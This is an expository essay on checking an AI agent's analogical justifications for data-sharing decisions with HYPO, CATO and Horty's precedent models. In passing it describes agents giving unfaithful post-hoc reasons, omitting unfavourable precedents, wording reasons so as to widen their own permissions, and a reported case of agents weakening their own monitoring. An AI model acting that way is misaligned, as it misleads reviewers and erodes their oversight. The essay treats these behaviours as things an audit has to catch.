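# Formal argumentation as a check on an AI's analogical justifications

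## What an AI claims when it says a case is like an approved one

Researchers in formal argumentation, a field of artificial intelligence and logic, represent arguments and the conflicts between them as mathematical objects. A program can then compute which conclusions still hold given the recorded objections. The field has close ties to the study of legal reasoning, since lawyers often argue from precedent, defending an outcome by citing an earlier case that a court decided the same way. An AI agent (a language model that carries out tasks with software tools) may likewise justify a step by citing a similar one that somebody approved. This is an argument by analogy, and a formal model of argument offers a way to check it that does not depend on how well the agent words it.

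In this example, an organisation's AI agent handles requests to share data. A human reviewer has already decided some requests, and the organisation records five features of each one.

| Factor | Meaning | Favours |
|---|---|---|
| a | the request is for anonymised data | approval |
| b | a confidentiality agreement binds the recipient | approval |
| e | the organisation can revoke access later | approval |
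| x | the recipient is outside the organisation | refusal |
| y | the data include health records | refusal |

Researchers in AI and law call such features factors. A factor is a relevant fact pattern that is either present or absent in a case and favours one outcome. Here a, b and e are pro factors, which favour approval, and x and y are con factors, which favour refusal.

The record holds two decisions. In case K1, the factors were {a, b, x}, and the reviewer approved the request because of b, the confidentiality agreement. In case K2, the factors were {a, x, y}, and the reviewer refused the request because of y, the health records. A new request, N, has the factors {a, b, x, y}. In it, an outside laboratory that has signed a confidentiality agreement wants anonymised health records. The agent recommends approval, arguing that N is like K1.

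### The parts of the claim

When an agent says "N is like K1", it asserts that K1 is an approved case, meaning that somebody with the authority to decide approved that request. It also asserts that N shares a, b and x with K1. Factors a and b are pro factors, while x is a con factor, but sharing x also helps the agent's argument. The reviewer approved K1 although the recipient was an outsider, so the mere fact that N's recipient is also an outsider gives no reason to treat N differently.

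The agent also leaves out that N involves health records and K1 did not. By still calling the two cases alike, it asserts that y makes no difference to the outcome. K1 does not support this, because the reviewer who approved K1 weighed a confidentiality agreement against an outside recipient but never had to weigh one against health records.

Lawyers call a difference that weakens the analogy between two cases a distinction. Many differences don't weaken it. If N also had e, revocable access, it would differ from K1 in one more respect, but approval would be easier to defend. In an argument for approval, the distinctions are the con factors that the new case has and the approved case lacked, and the pro factors that the approved case had and the new case lacks. The only distinction between K1 and N is y.

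Finally, the agent moves from "the reviewer approved K1" to "approve N". K1 alone can't support this step, because it is not the only decision on record. N also shares a, x and y with K2, which the reviewer refused. Somebody who wanted to refuse N could say that it is like K2, and the obvious reply would be to point out a distinction, that N has a confidentiality agreement and K2 had none. A check therefore has to look at the case base, the full record of approvals and refusals, because an agent can cite K1 and omit K2 without saying anything false.

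N shares three factors with each of the two precedents, K1 and K2, and differs from each by one, so counting factors does not help to choose between them.

### Why resemblance alone proves nothing

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman gave a general argument in *Seven Strictures on Similarity* (1970) that a finer measure of resemblance could not break the tie.

Goodman tested the natural definitions of similarity in turn. If two things are similar when they share at least one property, then everything is similar to everything, since any two things share some property. If they must share all their properties, then no two things are similar. A more sensible definition is that one pair of things is more alike than another if it has more properties in common. Goodman replied that every pair has equally many properties in common, if we treat a property as the class of all the things that have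 it. A world of n things has 2ⁿ − 1 such classes, leaving out the empty one. Each of the n − 2 things outside a given pair may be in a class or out of it, so 2ⁿ⁻² classes contain both members of the pair, whichever pair we choose. In a world of three things, for example, every pair shares exactly two properties, membership of the class of those two and membership of the class of all three. In an infinite world, the counts are infinite and equal.

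Most of these classes are irrelevant to a decision about data, such as the class whose only members are request N and the reviewer's bicycle. Goodman agreed that it would be more to the point to consider only important properties and add up their importance instead of their number, but he objected that importance shifts with context and interest. At an airport check-in desk, a bystander may compare bags by shape and colour, the pilot by weight, and the passenger by destination and owner. Or suppose two glasses hold colourless liquid and a third holds red. The colourless pair seem most alike until a thirsty person learns that the red liquid is dyed water and one of the colourless ones is hydrochloric acid.

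In the data-sharing example, splitting one factor into two can change whether N shares more factors with K1 or K2, even though the requests stay the same. If we split b into "the recipient has signed an agreement" and "the agreement carries penalties for a breach", and both hold in K1 and N, then N shares four factors with K1 and three with K2. If we instead leave b whole and split y into "diagnoses" and "prescriptions", with both present in K2 and N, then N shares three factors with K1 and four with K2.

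Goodman concluded that "is similar to" works as "little more than a blank to be filled". Once somebody fills the blank, the word "similar" adds nothing. "N is like K1 in that a confidentiality agreement binds the recipient" means only that such an agreement binds the recipient in both cases. This makes an AI's claim easier to check, because it replaces a vague claim of likeness with a specific claim about b that a person can verify.

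Goodman also observed that a person told to "Do that again" may well have to ask whether "that" means swatting a fly or making a certain movement of the arm. Similarly, a reviewer who approved K1 may have approved sharing anonymised data, sharing with that particular recipient, or sharing with anybody who signs an agreement. Goodman made a related point about prediction. Many curves fit any set of points on a graph, so wherever the next point falls, it continues some pattern in the earlier ones. The same is true of the decisions on K1 and K2. The rule "approve exactly when there is a confidentiality agreement" fits both, and so does "refuse exactly when there are health records". Approving N would be consistent with the first rule and refusing it with the second, so an agent that appeals to consistency tells the reviewer nothing until it names the pattern it means.

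Legal theorists have met the same difficulty. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), an essay that likens AI models to judges, describes how it arises for Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar who sees analogy as the characteristic form of legal reasoning. Sunstein granted that everything resembles everything else in infinitely many ways, so analogical reasoning depends on criteria of relevance that must come from elsewhere. He still defended analogy because people who disagree about justice in general can often agree on a particular case and on a modest reason for it. He thought such convictions about particular cases deserve priority over grand theory. Caputo reports that Sunstein later conceded that some theory is necessary for choosing among the possible analogies.

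So Goodman's objection leaves room for a check on analogies, but it shows that the check must start with a list of the features that count and the side each one favours. If the purpose is to test an AI's claim, the AI should not supply that list while making the claim. An agent free to choose its own factors could make the count favour it every time, as the splitting of b and y showed.

### Proposals to steer AI by decided cases

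Several research groups want to design AI systems that reason from decided cases, which makes the origin of the list a practical problem. Their work is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in accordance with human intentions and values, which developers commonly pursue by writing general principles for a model to follow. In *Case Repositories*, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2023) proposed complementing such principles with a collection of judged examples. They started from 33 questions about legal problems, many of them from an online forum. In one, the owner of a mobile game company that runs advertisements and sells user data asks what the company's legal strategy should be. Lawyers then named the considerations that would affect how an AI ought to answer, including where the game operates, whether minors play it, and whether the advertisers also collect data. Next, a language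 model wrote variants of the question, changing one consideration at a time. For example, the advertisers might collect no data, collect it and keep it, or pass it on to the company. Members of the public rate how appropriate and how harmful various kinds of answer would be, and the judged cases become precedents for new ones.

Feng and colleagues call the lawyers' considerations "key dimensions". (In research on legal argument, "dimension" has a narrower sense, a relevant feature that comes in degrees, such as how many outsiders know a secret.) These dimensions fill Goodman's blank, and people with relevant experience choose them before any particular dispute arises. *(A)I Am Not a Lawyer, But* (Cheong, Xia and colleagues, 2024) gives a fuller account of what 20 legal experts came up with. It lists 25 dimensions, including the user's location and intent, existing contracts, the stakes, and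 the effect on other people. Some, such as the accuracy of the AI, are not features of the user's case. The experts also disagreed about which answers were appropriate, so a list drawn up in this way is a considered choice that others might have made differently, but it is on the record and people can argue about it.

Besides adding to the stock, the variants can show which differences matter. When two cases differ in only one respect and people judge them differently, that respect is evidently the reason. K1 and N differ only in y, so a reviewer's ruling on N would show whether health records outweigh a confidentiality agreement.

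Caputo suggests instead that a sense of which cases are alike should emerge as a model generates many variations and people deliberate about them, without experts defining likeness beforehand. That may well suit a public process for forming values, where people don't want a panel of lawyers to set the agenda, but it is much less suited to checking an individual justification, because the reviewer has no fixed list to hold the agent to. *Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang, 2023) has a similar weakness as a check. Its procedure is to find past cases that may be relevant, select the precedents among them, and reach a judgment. People carry out these steps in one version, but in the other a language model is the decision-maker, so it evaluates the same precedents that are supposed to guide its decision.

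Caputo prefers cases to principles because he thinks they make a model more predictable. A model told to be "just" fills in the meaning of the word from its training data, in ways its developers can hardly foresee, whereas a set of decided cases gives the word content that the developers have picked and can inspect. He wrote most of the essay in 2024, before the case-repository approach had been used to train a language model. Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since trained models on a related idea in *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*. They trained models on reasoning from either a long code of safety rules or a short, general rule with illustrative cases, then attacked them with an automated method for getting round safeguards. With LLaMA-3-8B, a small open model, the attack succeeded 44% of the time before the training, 38% after training on the long code and 30% after training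 on cases. With a second small model, the two approaches were almost level, at 80% and 79%. When the researchers put the material into LLaMA-3-8B's prompt without training the model, both kinds made it easier to attack than no material did, although the cases had a smaller effect than the code.

Cases beat the long code in all of these comparisons, by margins ranging from large to negligible. More important here, Jin and colleagues scored only the models' final responses, not their reasoning. Their results are evidence that training on cases can change what a model does, but they were never meant to show that a model which cites a case has relied on it or compared it soundly with the new one.

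In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) place this work in a wider programme for applying law to alignment. One of their three lines of research would adapt methods of legal interpretation, including analogy from precedent, to guide AI systems in situations that no rule foresees. But they think AI systems cannot yet make the complex normative judgments that such reasoning requires. If they are right, a repository of good decisions is not enough, and somebody also has to examine the comparisons that the systems draw from it.

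Permissions for AI agents are the closest practical counterpart to the data-sharing example. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant that learns from a user's past data-sharing decisions and decides later requests on the user's behalf. It is meant to spare people repeated prompts, since an agent booking a flight may need many pieces of personal information. Using 205 participants' answers to invented scenarios, the assistant predicted decisions with 85.1% accuracy. With no history from the user, it reached 66.9%, and a history of one to four queries improved on that by 10.8%. Its accuracy comes partly from the decisions of similar users.

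An accuracy of 85% still means about one wrong decision in seven. More important, predicting what the user would say does not justify the decision, because a prediction can be right without identifying any factor that makes the new request like an old one. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a permission set in advance may also not fit a later context, and tests plain-language rules under which some later requests go back to the user. Agents sometimes stretch a permission. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents had read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring.

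### Three questions about the same claim

To decide whether to accept that N is like K1, the reviewer has to answer three questions, which require different kinds of evidence.

The claim that a case is like an approved one assumes that the factor lists describe both cases correctly. A formal comparison works on lists such as {a, b, x, y}, which a person or program must first extract from emails, contracts and data files. If the agent leaves y off the list for N, N becomes {a, b, x}, which is identical to K1, and even a rigorous comparison will find no difference. A listed factor may also be wrong in a subtler way. The confidentiality agreement may have expired last month, or "anonymised" may mean that someone deleted the names but left the dates of birth and postcodes. Errors in the record of the approved case can also mislead. If the record gave anonymisation as the reason for approving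 K1, when the reviewer's reason was the confidentiality agreement, K1 would appear to support approval for recipients who had signed nothing.

To check whether the comparison supports the outcome, one assumes the lists are correct and works out what follows from them, given every decision in the case base. This is the main subject of formal models, beginning with HYPO, a 1980s program that argued about trade-secret cases. The case base may permit only one outcome for N, or it may permit either. If it permits either, the agent's recommendation is acceptable, but its justification claims too much because it presents an open choice as one the reviewer has already made.

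An AI that cites an approved case may not have used the comparison to reach its decision. It might decide to share the data because that completes its task, and only afterwards search the record for a case that looks suitable. Researchers who study language models call an explanation unfaithful when it does not reflect what produced the answer. People also find analogies after deciding. Caputo recounts Sunstein's criticism of *Buck v. Bell*, the 1927 decision in which the United States Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilisation. In Sunstein's reading, Justice Holmes wanted the result because of a broad principle of public welfare and added the analogies afterwards.

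The answers can differ. An agent may list y correctly and then ignore it, which is a fault in the comparison, not the description. It may also present accurate lists and a sound comparison that had no influence on its recommendation. That last situation is arguably not a problem for deciding N, because if the facts are right and the case base supports approval, the reviewer can approve N whatever led the agent to recommend it. But an organisation that plans to let the agent handle the next hundred requests unsupervised is relying on "because of the confidentiality agreement" to predict what the agent will do when there is no agreement. It therefore needs evidence about the agent itself, such as whether the recommendation changes when someone removes K1 from the record.

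## Comparing cases by their factors: HYPO and CATO

Kevin Ashley and Edwina Rissland developed HYPO at the University of Massachusetts in the 1980s. The program generates arguments about trade secrets under United States law. In a typical dispute, one company (the plaintiff) claims that a competitor (the defendant) has taken confidential information about a product. The plaintiff has to show that the information was valuable and that the company made reasonable efforts to keep it secret. The defendant often replies that it developed the information itself or could have got it legitimately elsewhere.

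Everyday resemblance is a poor guide to such disputes. In *HYPO'S Legacy*, Bench-Capon recalls a line of cases in which a scaffold, a coffee urn and a bottle of aerated water, among other objects, counted as relevantly similar to a car because each was dangerous but did not look it. HYPO therefore compares cases only by features that matter to the legal question, which its designers called dimensions. The finished system had 13 dimensions and 33 cases.

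One dimension concerns secrets that the plaintiff disclosed voluntarily. In *Modelling Legal Argument*, Ashley (1986) gives this dimension prerequisites (the two companies compete, the defendant had access to the plaintiff's product information, and the plaintiff told some outsiders), a quantity (how many outsiders) and a direction (the more outsiders, the weaker the plaintiff's position). According to Bench-Capon, ten of the 13 dimensions had at most two values in practice, so they worked much like the factors in the data-sharing example.

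### From the facts to the closest cases

In *Compare and Contrast*, Ashley and Rissland (1987) follow the program through a dispute modelled on the real case *Crown Industries v. Kawneer*. Crown had developed a hydraulic power pack for automatic doors and complained that Kawneer used its secrets to build a competing product. Crown had itself disclosed information about the power pack to a few outsiders.

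A person enters the facts, and the program finds which dimensions apply. It also finds near misses, which are dimensions with only some of their prerequisites met. In Crown's case, voluntary disclosure applied. Disclosure under restrictions was a near miss, because Crown had told outsiders its secrets but none of them had agreed to keep them confidential.

HYPO then retrieves the past cases that share at least one dimension with the new case and arranges them by how "on point" they are. One past case is more on point than another if it shares with the new case all the dimensions that the other shares, plus at least one more. In symbols, if N, K and K′ are the sets of dimensions in the new case and two past cases, K is more on point than K′ when K′ ∩ N is a proper subset of K ∩ N. A case is most on point when no other case is more on point.

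The number of shared features does not affect this ordering. Bench-Capon gives an example in which one past case shares three dimensions with a new dispute and another shares two. The first is not more on point, because its three shared dimensions do not include both of the second's. Splitting factors could change a simple count in favour of K1 or K2, but it does not change this ordering. If we split b into two factors that always occur together, K1 shares four factors with N instead of three, but the shared set still lacks y, so K1 still does not outrank K2.

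In the data-sharing example, K1 shares {a, b, x} with N, and K2 shares {a, x, y}. Neither set contains the other. Only a case that shared all four of N's factors could outrank either one, and the record has no such case, so both are most on point. HYPO would therefore retrieve both an approval and a refusal, whichever one the agent had cited.

### The three-step argument

After ordering the cases, HYPO produces an argument in three steps. One side cites a past case, the other responds, and the first rebuts the response. In arguing for Kawneer, the program first cited the two most on-point cases, *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana*, in which the defendants won after the plaintiffs had disclosed their secrets to outsiders.

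A side can respond in two ways, and HYPO used both for Crown. It distinguished *Midland-Ross* because the plaintiff there had told 100 outsiders, while Crown had told only a handful. It also cited a counterexample (a past case with the opposite outcome), *Data General*, where the plaintiff had told 6,000 outsiders and still won.

The rebuttal for Kawneer distinguished *Data General* in turn, because the outsiders in that case had agreed to keep the secret and the outsiders in Crown's case had not.

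Roth (2003), in *Case-based reasoning in the law*, explains that the strongest counterexample in HYPO is the trumping counterexample, which is more on point than the case it answers. *Data General* did not trump *Midland-Ross*, but it fits Roth's description of a boundary counterexample, a case in which one side lost although some feature favoured it to an extreme degree. The company in *Data General* won despite disclosing its secret to 6,000 outsiders, so the number of outsiders can hardly decide a case alone.

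Run on N, the three steps give one argument for approval and another for refusal.

| Step | Arguing for approval | Arguing for refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Cite | The reviewer approved K1, which also had anonymised data, a confidentiality agreement and an outside recipient. | The reviewer refused K2, which also had anonymised data, an outside recipient and health records. |
| Respond | N includes health records and K1 did not. The reviewer refused K2. | N has a confidentiality agreement and K2 did not. The reviewer approved K1. |
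| Rebut | K2 had no confidentiality agreement. | K1 had no health records. |

Both columns use the same material, and each case is a counterexample to the other but does not trump it. The agent's justification contains only what is in the top left cell of the table.

In Ashley's design, the program chooses which case to cite by looking ahead, as a chess program does. It works out the best reply to each candidate and cites the case whose best reply is weakest. An agent that chose precedents this way would, like an advocate, show the reviewer the most favourable view of the record and mention a refusal only if someone raised one against it.

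### Testing a comparison with hypothetical cases

HYPO takes its name from hypotheticals, the invented cases that lawyers use to test an argument. After producing an argument, the program changes a fact and runs the comparison again. In the Crown dispute, the changed fact was that the outsiders had agreed to keep the secret. *Data General* then shared two dimensions with the new case, while *Midland-Ross* and *Yokana* shared only one of them. This made *Data General* more on point than either and gave Crown's side a trumping counterexample. A lawyer can use this result to identify the fact most worth asking about.

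We can vary N in the same way. Without the health records, N has the same factors as K1, so someone arguing for refusal can no longer distinguish K1. Without the confidentiality agreement, N has the same factors as K2. If the organisation could revoke access later (factor e), K1 and K2 would both stay most on point, because neither had e. Someone arguing for approval could then distinguish K2 on a second ground, but the objection about health records would remain.

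Hypotheticals can also test the reason behind a decision. Ashley took examples from oral argument in the United States Supreme Court. In *Sony v. Universal City Studios*, the film studios' lawyer argued that Sony was liable for copyright infringement if it sold video recorders knowing that buyers would copy protected programmes. A justice asked whether Xerox would then be liable because it knew that some people made illegal copies on its machines. The lawyer conceded that he would have to say yes to be consistent, and the justice called this a rather extreme position.

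A reviewer can question the agent in the same way. If the agent's reason for approving N is the confidentiality agreement, the reviewer might describe a request with the factors {b, x, y}, in which the same laboratory has signed the same agreement but wants health records that include patients' names. If the agent recommends approving this request, it has committed itself to a rule that few organisations would accept. If it recommends refusal, the agreement was not a sufficient reason for approving N, and the agent's justification should also have mentioned anonymisation.

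Bench-Capon thinks the final version of HYPO made less use of hypotheticals than one might have hoped. Hypotheticals are still an easy test for a reviewer, who only needs to change one factor and ask the AI again.

### How CATO weighs a distinction

HYPO can find the differences between two cases, but it cannot explain why a difference matters. Ashley and his student Vincent Aleven built CATO at the University of Pittsburgh in the 1990s to teach law students to argue with cases. CATO describes a case by 26 factors, 13 favouring each side, and its case base grew to 148 cases. Factors are simpler than dimensions, but they lose information. The same factor may apply to a plaintiff that told its secret to five outsiders and one that told 5,000, just as x treats one outside laboratory and 200 outside companies alike.

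*Using a Well-Structured Model to Teach in an Ill-Structured Domain* (Aleven and Ashley, 1995) illustrates the comparison with a dispute involving Motorola. The plaintiff could cite *Aries*, a case its plaintiff had won, because both disputes involved a confidentiality agreement and security measures. The defendant could answer with *Eaton*, a case its defendant had won. *Eaton* trumped *Aries* because it shared those two factors with the Motorola dispute, plus three that favoured the defendant: the agreement was not specific, competitors knew the information, and the defendant had developed its own. In the data-sharing example, K2 cannot trump K1 because it lacks the confidentiality agreement that K1 and N share.

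CATO's main addition was a factor hierarchy, a diagram that links each factor to the broader concerns it bears on. For instance, security measures are evidence that the plaintiff made efforts to maintain secrecy, which is evidence that the information was a trade secret. A waiver of confidentiality is evidence against such efforts. Each link is either strong or weak. A factor with a strong link to a concern blocks any opposing factor in the same case that has only a weak link to it. In Roth's example, a plaintiff took security measures (a weak link) but also waived confidentiality (a strong one), so CATO would not conclude that the plaintiff had made efforts to maintain secrecy.

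The hierarchy lets a person argue about whether a distinction matters. They can downplay it by arguing that the cases are alike at the level of the underlying concern. They can do this by substitution, finding a different factor in the other case that bears on the same concern in the same direction, or by cancellation, finding a factor that counteracts the distinction. They can emphasise a distinction by arguing that the cases also differ at that level. Later researchers made these moves more formal. For example, Wyner, Bench-Capon and Atkinson restated them as argument schemes in *Towards Formalising Argumentation about Legal Cases*.

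*Using Issues to Explain Legal Decisions* (Bench-Capon, 2021) gives an example of a good substitution and a bad cancellation. A plaintiff cites a past case in which the defendant obtained the secret by deception. In the new case, the defendant bribed an employee instead. Bribery is a reasonable substitute for deception because both are improper means of getting information. The new case also has a weakness that the old one lacked, because a competitor could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart. The bribery is a poor way to cancel this weakness, since the defendant's behavior has nothing to do with how easy the secret was to discover. CATO allows one factor to substitute for or cancel another only if both lead up to a common concern, and the argument is more persuasive the closer that concern is to the factors.

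### Does the difference between K1 and N matter?

Suppose the organisation links its factors to one concern, harm to the people the data describe. An outside recipient (x) and health records (y) increase this concern, while anonymisation (a) and a confidentiality agreement (b) reduce it. The agent wants to downplay y, the only distinction between K1 and N.

The agent could try substitution, arguing that N presents the same kind of risk as K1. K1 had no health records, but it had an outside recipient, which also raises the concern about harm. This means the reviewer approved K1 despite a risk to the people in the data. The agent could also try cancellation, arguing that health records do little harm when they carry no names and the recipient has promised not to pass them on.

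K2 weakens these arguments. The data in K2 were also anonymised, but the reviewer still refused the request because of the health records, so anonymisation did not cancel y there. The recipient in K2 was also an outsider, yet the reviewer gave the health records as the reason for refusing. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that the reviewer considers health records more serious than an outside recipient, which would make x a poor substitute for y. The agent's best remaining argument is that the confidentiality agreement cancels y. Neither case tests this, because K2 had no agreement and K1 had no health records.

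*Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (Zhang, Grabmair and colleagues, 2025) uses CATO's ideas to test language models and defines when a distinction is significant. The definition starts from effective support, which a factor gives to a concern if its link to the concern is strong, or if the link is weak and no opposing factor blocks it. The definition then considers a pro factor that the past case had and the new case lacks, and a concern that this factor supports.

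- The distinction can be downplayed if another pro factor in the new case gives effective support to the same concern.
- It can be emphasised if no pro factor in the new case does so.
- It is significant if and only if it can be emphasised and cannot be downplayed.

For a single concern, the first two conditions are opposites, so exactly one of them holds. The third condition matters when a factor bears on several concerns, because it may then be possible to emphasise the distinction for one concern and downplay it for another. Such a distinction is not significant. The definition of downplaying covers substitution but not cancellation.

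The distinction y is a con factor that only the new case has, so we reverse the test and look for another con factor in K1 that supports the concern about harm. The only one is x. If x has a strong link to the concern, it gives effective support, so the agent can downplay y, and y is not significant. If x has only a weak link and anonymisation (a) has a strong one, anonymisation blocks the support from x in K1. No con factor there then effectively raises the concern about harm, so y is significant.

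The result depends on whether somebody labelled one link strong or weak, and on how finely that person divided the concerns. If the organisation split "harm" into two concerns, one for how sensitive the data are and one for how far they may spread, y would belong to the first and x to the second. An outside recipient could then no longer substitute for health records, and y would be significant however strong the links were. Somebody other than the agent therefore has to supply both the hierarchy and the list of factors before the agent makes its claim.

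### Arguments without a verdict

HYPO and CATO generate debates but do not compute who should win, so Prakken describes both as primarily rhetorical. Their designers intended this. Ashley and Rissland wrote that in reasoning from cases "there seldom is one right answer", and Roth quotes Ashley's later view that the law has no weighting scheme for resolving competing factors. HYPO does give a rough indication of an argument's strength. A side has a strong argument if all the most on-point cases favour it, but for N those cases are split.

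Roth notes that HYPO is meant to produce realistic arguments, so an arguer may cite a case even when it differs from the new one in a way that undermines the analogy. On-pointness measures only what two cases share, so a high position in the ordering does not establish that the new case should have the same outcome. In Roth's own theory, a past case counts as a precedent only if the new case supports the outcome at least as well, although he leaves open whether legal practice is that strict. Under this test, the health records prevent K1 from being a precedent for approving N, and the agreement prevents K2 from being a precedent for refusing it.

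There is some evidence that the programs' arguments are good. In Aleven and Ashley's study of 17 first-year law students, CATO's answers to the final argument-making questions earned 78% of the available marks, while the two groups of students averaged 41% and 46%. This compares CATO only with beginners, and the marks were for arguing well, not for reaching the right outcome. Ashley and Stefanie Brüninghaus later adapted both programs to predict the outcomes of 184 trade-secret cases. According to Bench-Capon, the adapted HYPO gave no prediction in 50 cases but was right in about 93% of the rest. If abstentions count as failures, HYPO was right in 68% of all cases and CATO in 77%.

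A program that argues both sides is useful for auditing an AI's justification even if it gives no verdict. The agent correctly said that N is like K1 but left out K2. If the auditor has the program argue for refusal, it will retrieve K2, because K2 is one of the two most on-point cases in the record, and it will also show that K1 had no health records. The auditor can then see, without knowing whether N deserves approval, that the agent needs to explain why a confidentiality agreement is enough when the data are health records.

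The program can raise that objection only if the factors are right. CATO works from a fixed vocabulary of factors, as Aleven and Ashley acknowledge, whereas lawyers can invent new terms for whatever they think relevant. An agent that leaves y off the list for N hides the distinction from K1. It also removes K2, the refusal, from the most on-point cases, because K2 then shares only a and x with N, which makes K1 more on point.

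## When a past decision settles a new case

HYPO and CATO can show that a lawyer could argue either way about N, but not whether the reviewer's earlier decisions leave any choice. John Horty, a philosopher at the University of Maryland, addressed this question in 2011 with two formal models of precedent. An outcome is forced if the case base permits no other, and a decision is free if it permits either. Horty's models let a program test whether K1 settles N, as the agent's justification implies.

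### Cases that are at least as strong

In the result model, a past decision binds only new cases that are at least as strong for the side that won. An approval therefore forces approval of any new request that has all the old one's pro factors and no additional con factors. Refusals work the same way with pro and con swapped. Let K⁺ and K⁻ be the pro and con factors of a past case, and F⁺ and F⁻ those of a new one.

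- If the reviewer approved K, approval of F is forced when K⁺ ⊆ F⁺ and F⁻ ⊆ K⁻.
- If the reviewer refused K, refusal of F is forced when K⁻ ⊆ F⁻ and F⁺ ⊆ K⁺.

N has every pro factor of K1, but it also has y, so K1 does not force approval. N has every con factor of K2, but it also has b, so K2 does not force refusal. N can therefore be decided either way.

By contrast, approval is forced for a request with the factors {a, b, e, x}. It has everything that favoured K1, the organisation can also revoke access later, and nothing new counts against it. If K1 deserved approval, this request deserves it even more. Lawyers call this reasoning a fortiori, and Horty (2025) now prefers the name "a fortiori model" in *The Logic of Precedent*. A tester can apply the same standard to an agent's own decisions, since an agent that approves one request should also approve a stronger one.

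Five factors allow 32 combinations. K1 forces approval in four of them, those with a and b but without y. K2 forces refusal in two, {x, y} and {a, x, y}. The other 26 are free, so an agent with this short record could seldom truthfully claim that a past decision had settled a request.

Henry Prakken, a computer scientist at Utrecht University, proved in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* (2021) that an outcome is forced in the result model exactly when some past case with that outcome has no relevant difference from the new one. These differences are the distinctions that HYPO and CATO look for. A program can therefore run the test by going through the case base once, looking for a precedent that nobody could distinguish, and for N it finds none.

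Prakken also proved that if two past cases with opposite outcomes both differ from the new case, neither set of differences can contain the other. The sets here are {y} and {b}. So an auditor can't choose between the two precedents by showing that one has all the other's differences and more.

### When the reviewer's reason counts

The result model does not account for the reviewer's reasons. For example, an outside laboratory that has signed a confidentiality agreement might request identifiable data that include no health records (factors {b, x}). The result model leaves the reviewer free to decide this request either way, because the data in K1 were anonymised and these are not. But the reviewer approved K1 because of the agreement, and may think that the agreement already settles the new request.

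Horty's reason model takes the stated reason into account. A reason is a set of one or more factors that favour the outcome, and a decision ranks its reason above all the opposing factors in the case. By approving K1 because of b, the reviewer ranked {b} above {x}. The ranking carries over when the reason gets stronger or the opposition weaker, so {b, e} also ranks above {x}. By refusing K2 because of y, the reviewer ranked {y} above {a}.

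A case base is inconsistent if its decisions rank one set of factors above another and also rank the second set above the first. Later decisions must keep a consistent case base consistent. An outcome is forced in a new case if only decisions with that outcome would keep the case base consistent.

The request {b, x} must be approved. Its only con factor is x, so a refusal would rank x above b, and K1 has already established that b ranks above x. With the same two decisions on record, the reason model settles 12 of the 32 combinations, twice as many as the result model. It forces approval in the eight that have b but not y, and refusal in the four that have y but neither b nor e.

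Horty proved that for consistent case bases the two models agree whenever each decision's reason includes all the factors that favoured its outcome. If the reviewer had approved K1 because of a and b together, K1 would bind the same requests in both models. A reviewer who cites fewer factors makes a stronger claim, because those few are then declared sufficient on their own.

### Four ways of deciding N

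N is free in the reason model too, but not every reason for deciding it is acceptable.

| Decision on N | Ranking it would add | Conflict with the record | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve because of b | {b} above {x, y} | none | yes |
| Approve because of a | {a} above {x, y} | K2 ranks {y} above {a} | no |
| Refuse because of y | {y} above {a, b} | none | yes |
| Refuse because of x | {x} above {a, b} | K1 ranks {b} above {x} | no |

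Approval because of a, the anonymisation, would contradict K2. If a outweighs x and y together, it also outweighs y alone, but in K2 the reviewer ranked y above a by refusing anonymised data because they were health records. Refusal because of x, the outside recipient, fails in the same way, because if x outweighs anonymisation and an agreement together, it must also outweigh the agreement alone. The other two reasons, b and y, cause no conflict because the reviewer has never weighed them against each other.

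The reason model therefore tests the reason as well as the outcome. If the agent recommends approving N "because the data are anonymised", the reviewer may accept the recommendation but has already rejected the justification, which a check on outcomes alone would miss.

An agent that cites K1 and the confidentiality agreement passes the test, but it still can't claim that K1 settles N. Approval would rank the agreement above an outside recipient and health records combined, and that ranking is not yet on record. To justify approval accurately, the agent would present the ranking as a new judgment and ask the reviewer to make it.

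The wording of the reason also matters for later requests. Suppose the reviewer approves N because of b alone. The reviewer has then ranked b above x and y together, and must also approve the hypothetical request {b, x, y}, in which the same laboratory wants health records with patients' names. If the reviewer had approved N because of a and b, the reviewer could still approve or refuse the request for names. An agent that drafts reasons for a busy reviewer to sign could therefore extend its own permissions by leaving out a factor. Each decision added to the record also settles more of the cases that were open.

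### Gaps and contradictions in the record

A factor list doesn't show why a factor is missing. If a is absent, the data may identify people, or nobody may have checked. Prakken examined what happens if the absence of a pro factor is treated as a con factor. This never changes which outcomes are forced in the result model, but it can in the reason model. For example, if "the data identify people" counts as a con factor, the request {b, x} has a con factor that K1 lacked, so K1 no longer forces approval.

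Somebody has to make that choice for each factor. In Prakken's example from trade-secret cases, bribing the plaintiff's employee weakens a defendant's case, but not bribing anybody doesn't necessarily strengthen it. In the data-sharing example, it seems sensible to count identifiable data against approval, but less obvious that the lack of revocable access should also count against it.

A record may also contain contradictory decisions. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example with two past cases. The plaintiff won the first and lost the second, even though the second was stronger for the plaintiff. A third case should then go to the plaintiff under the first decision and to the defendant under the second.

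Suppose another reviewer, unaware of K1, refuses the request {a, b, e, x} because the recipient is an outsider. In the result model, both outcomes are now forced for two combinations, {a, b, x} and {a, b, e, x}. In the reason model, both outcomes count as forced in every case under Horty's definition, even for requests unrelated to the contradiction, because no decision can make an inconsistent case base consistent again. An agent could then claim that precedent required whatever it wanted to do.

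An audit therefore has to check the record for consistency before relying on the reason model. Canavotto's *Precedential constraint derived from inconsistent case bases* offers another remedy, a generalisation of the model, suggested by Horty, that doesn't assume a consistent record. She shows that it handles contradictory case bases sensibly.

### Features that come in degrees

Suppose the organisation replaces factor x with a dimension, the number of outsiders who will see the data. In K1 that number was 20. A new request has a and b, and 30 outsiders will see the data. With factors, this request would be identical to K1, so the organisation would have to approve it. With the dimension, the case for approval is weaker than in K1 because more outsiders will see the data, so under the result model the organisation may decide either way. It would still have to approve the request if the number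 were 15.

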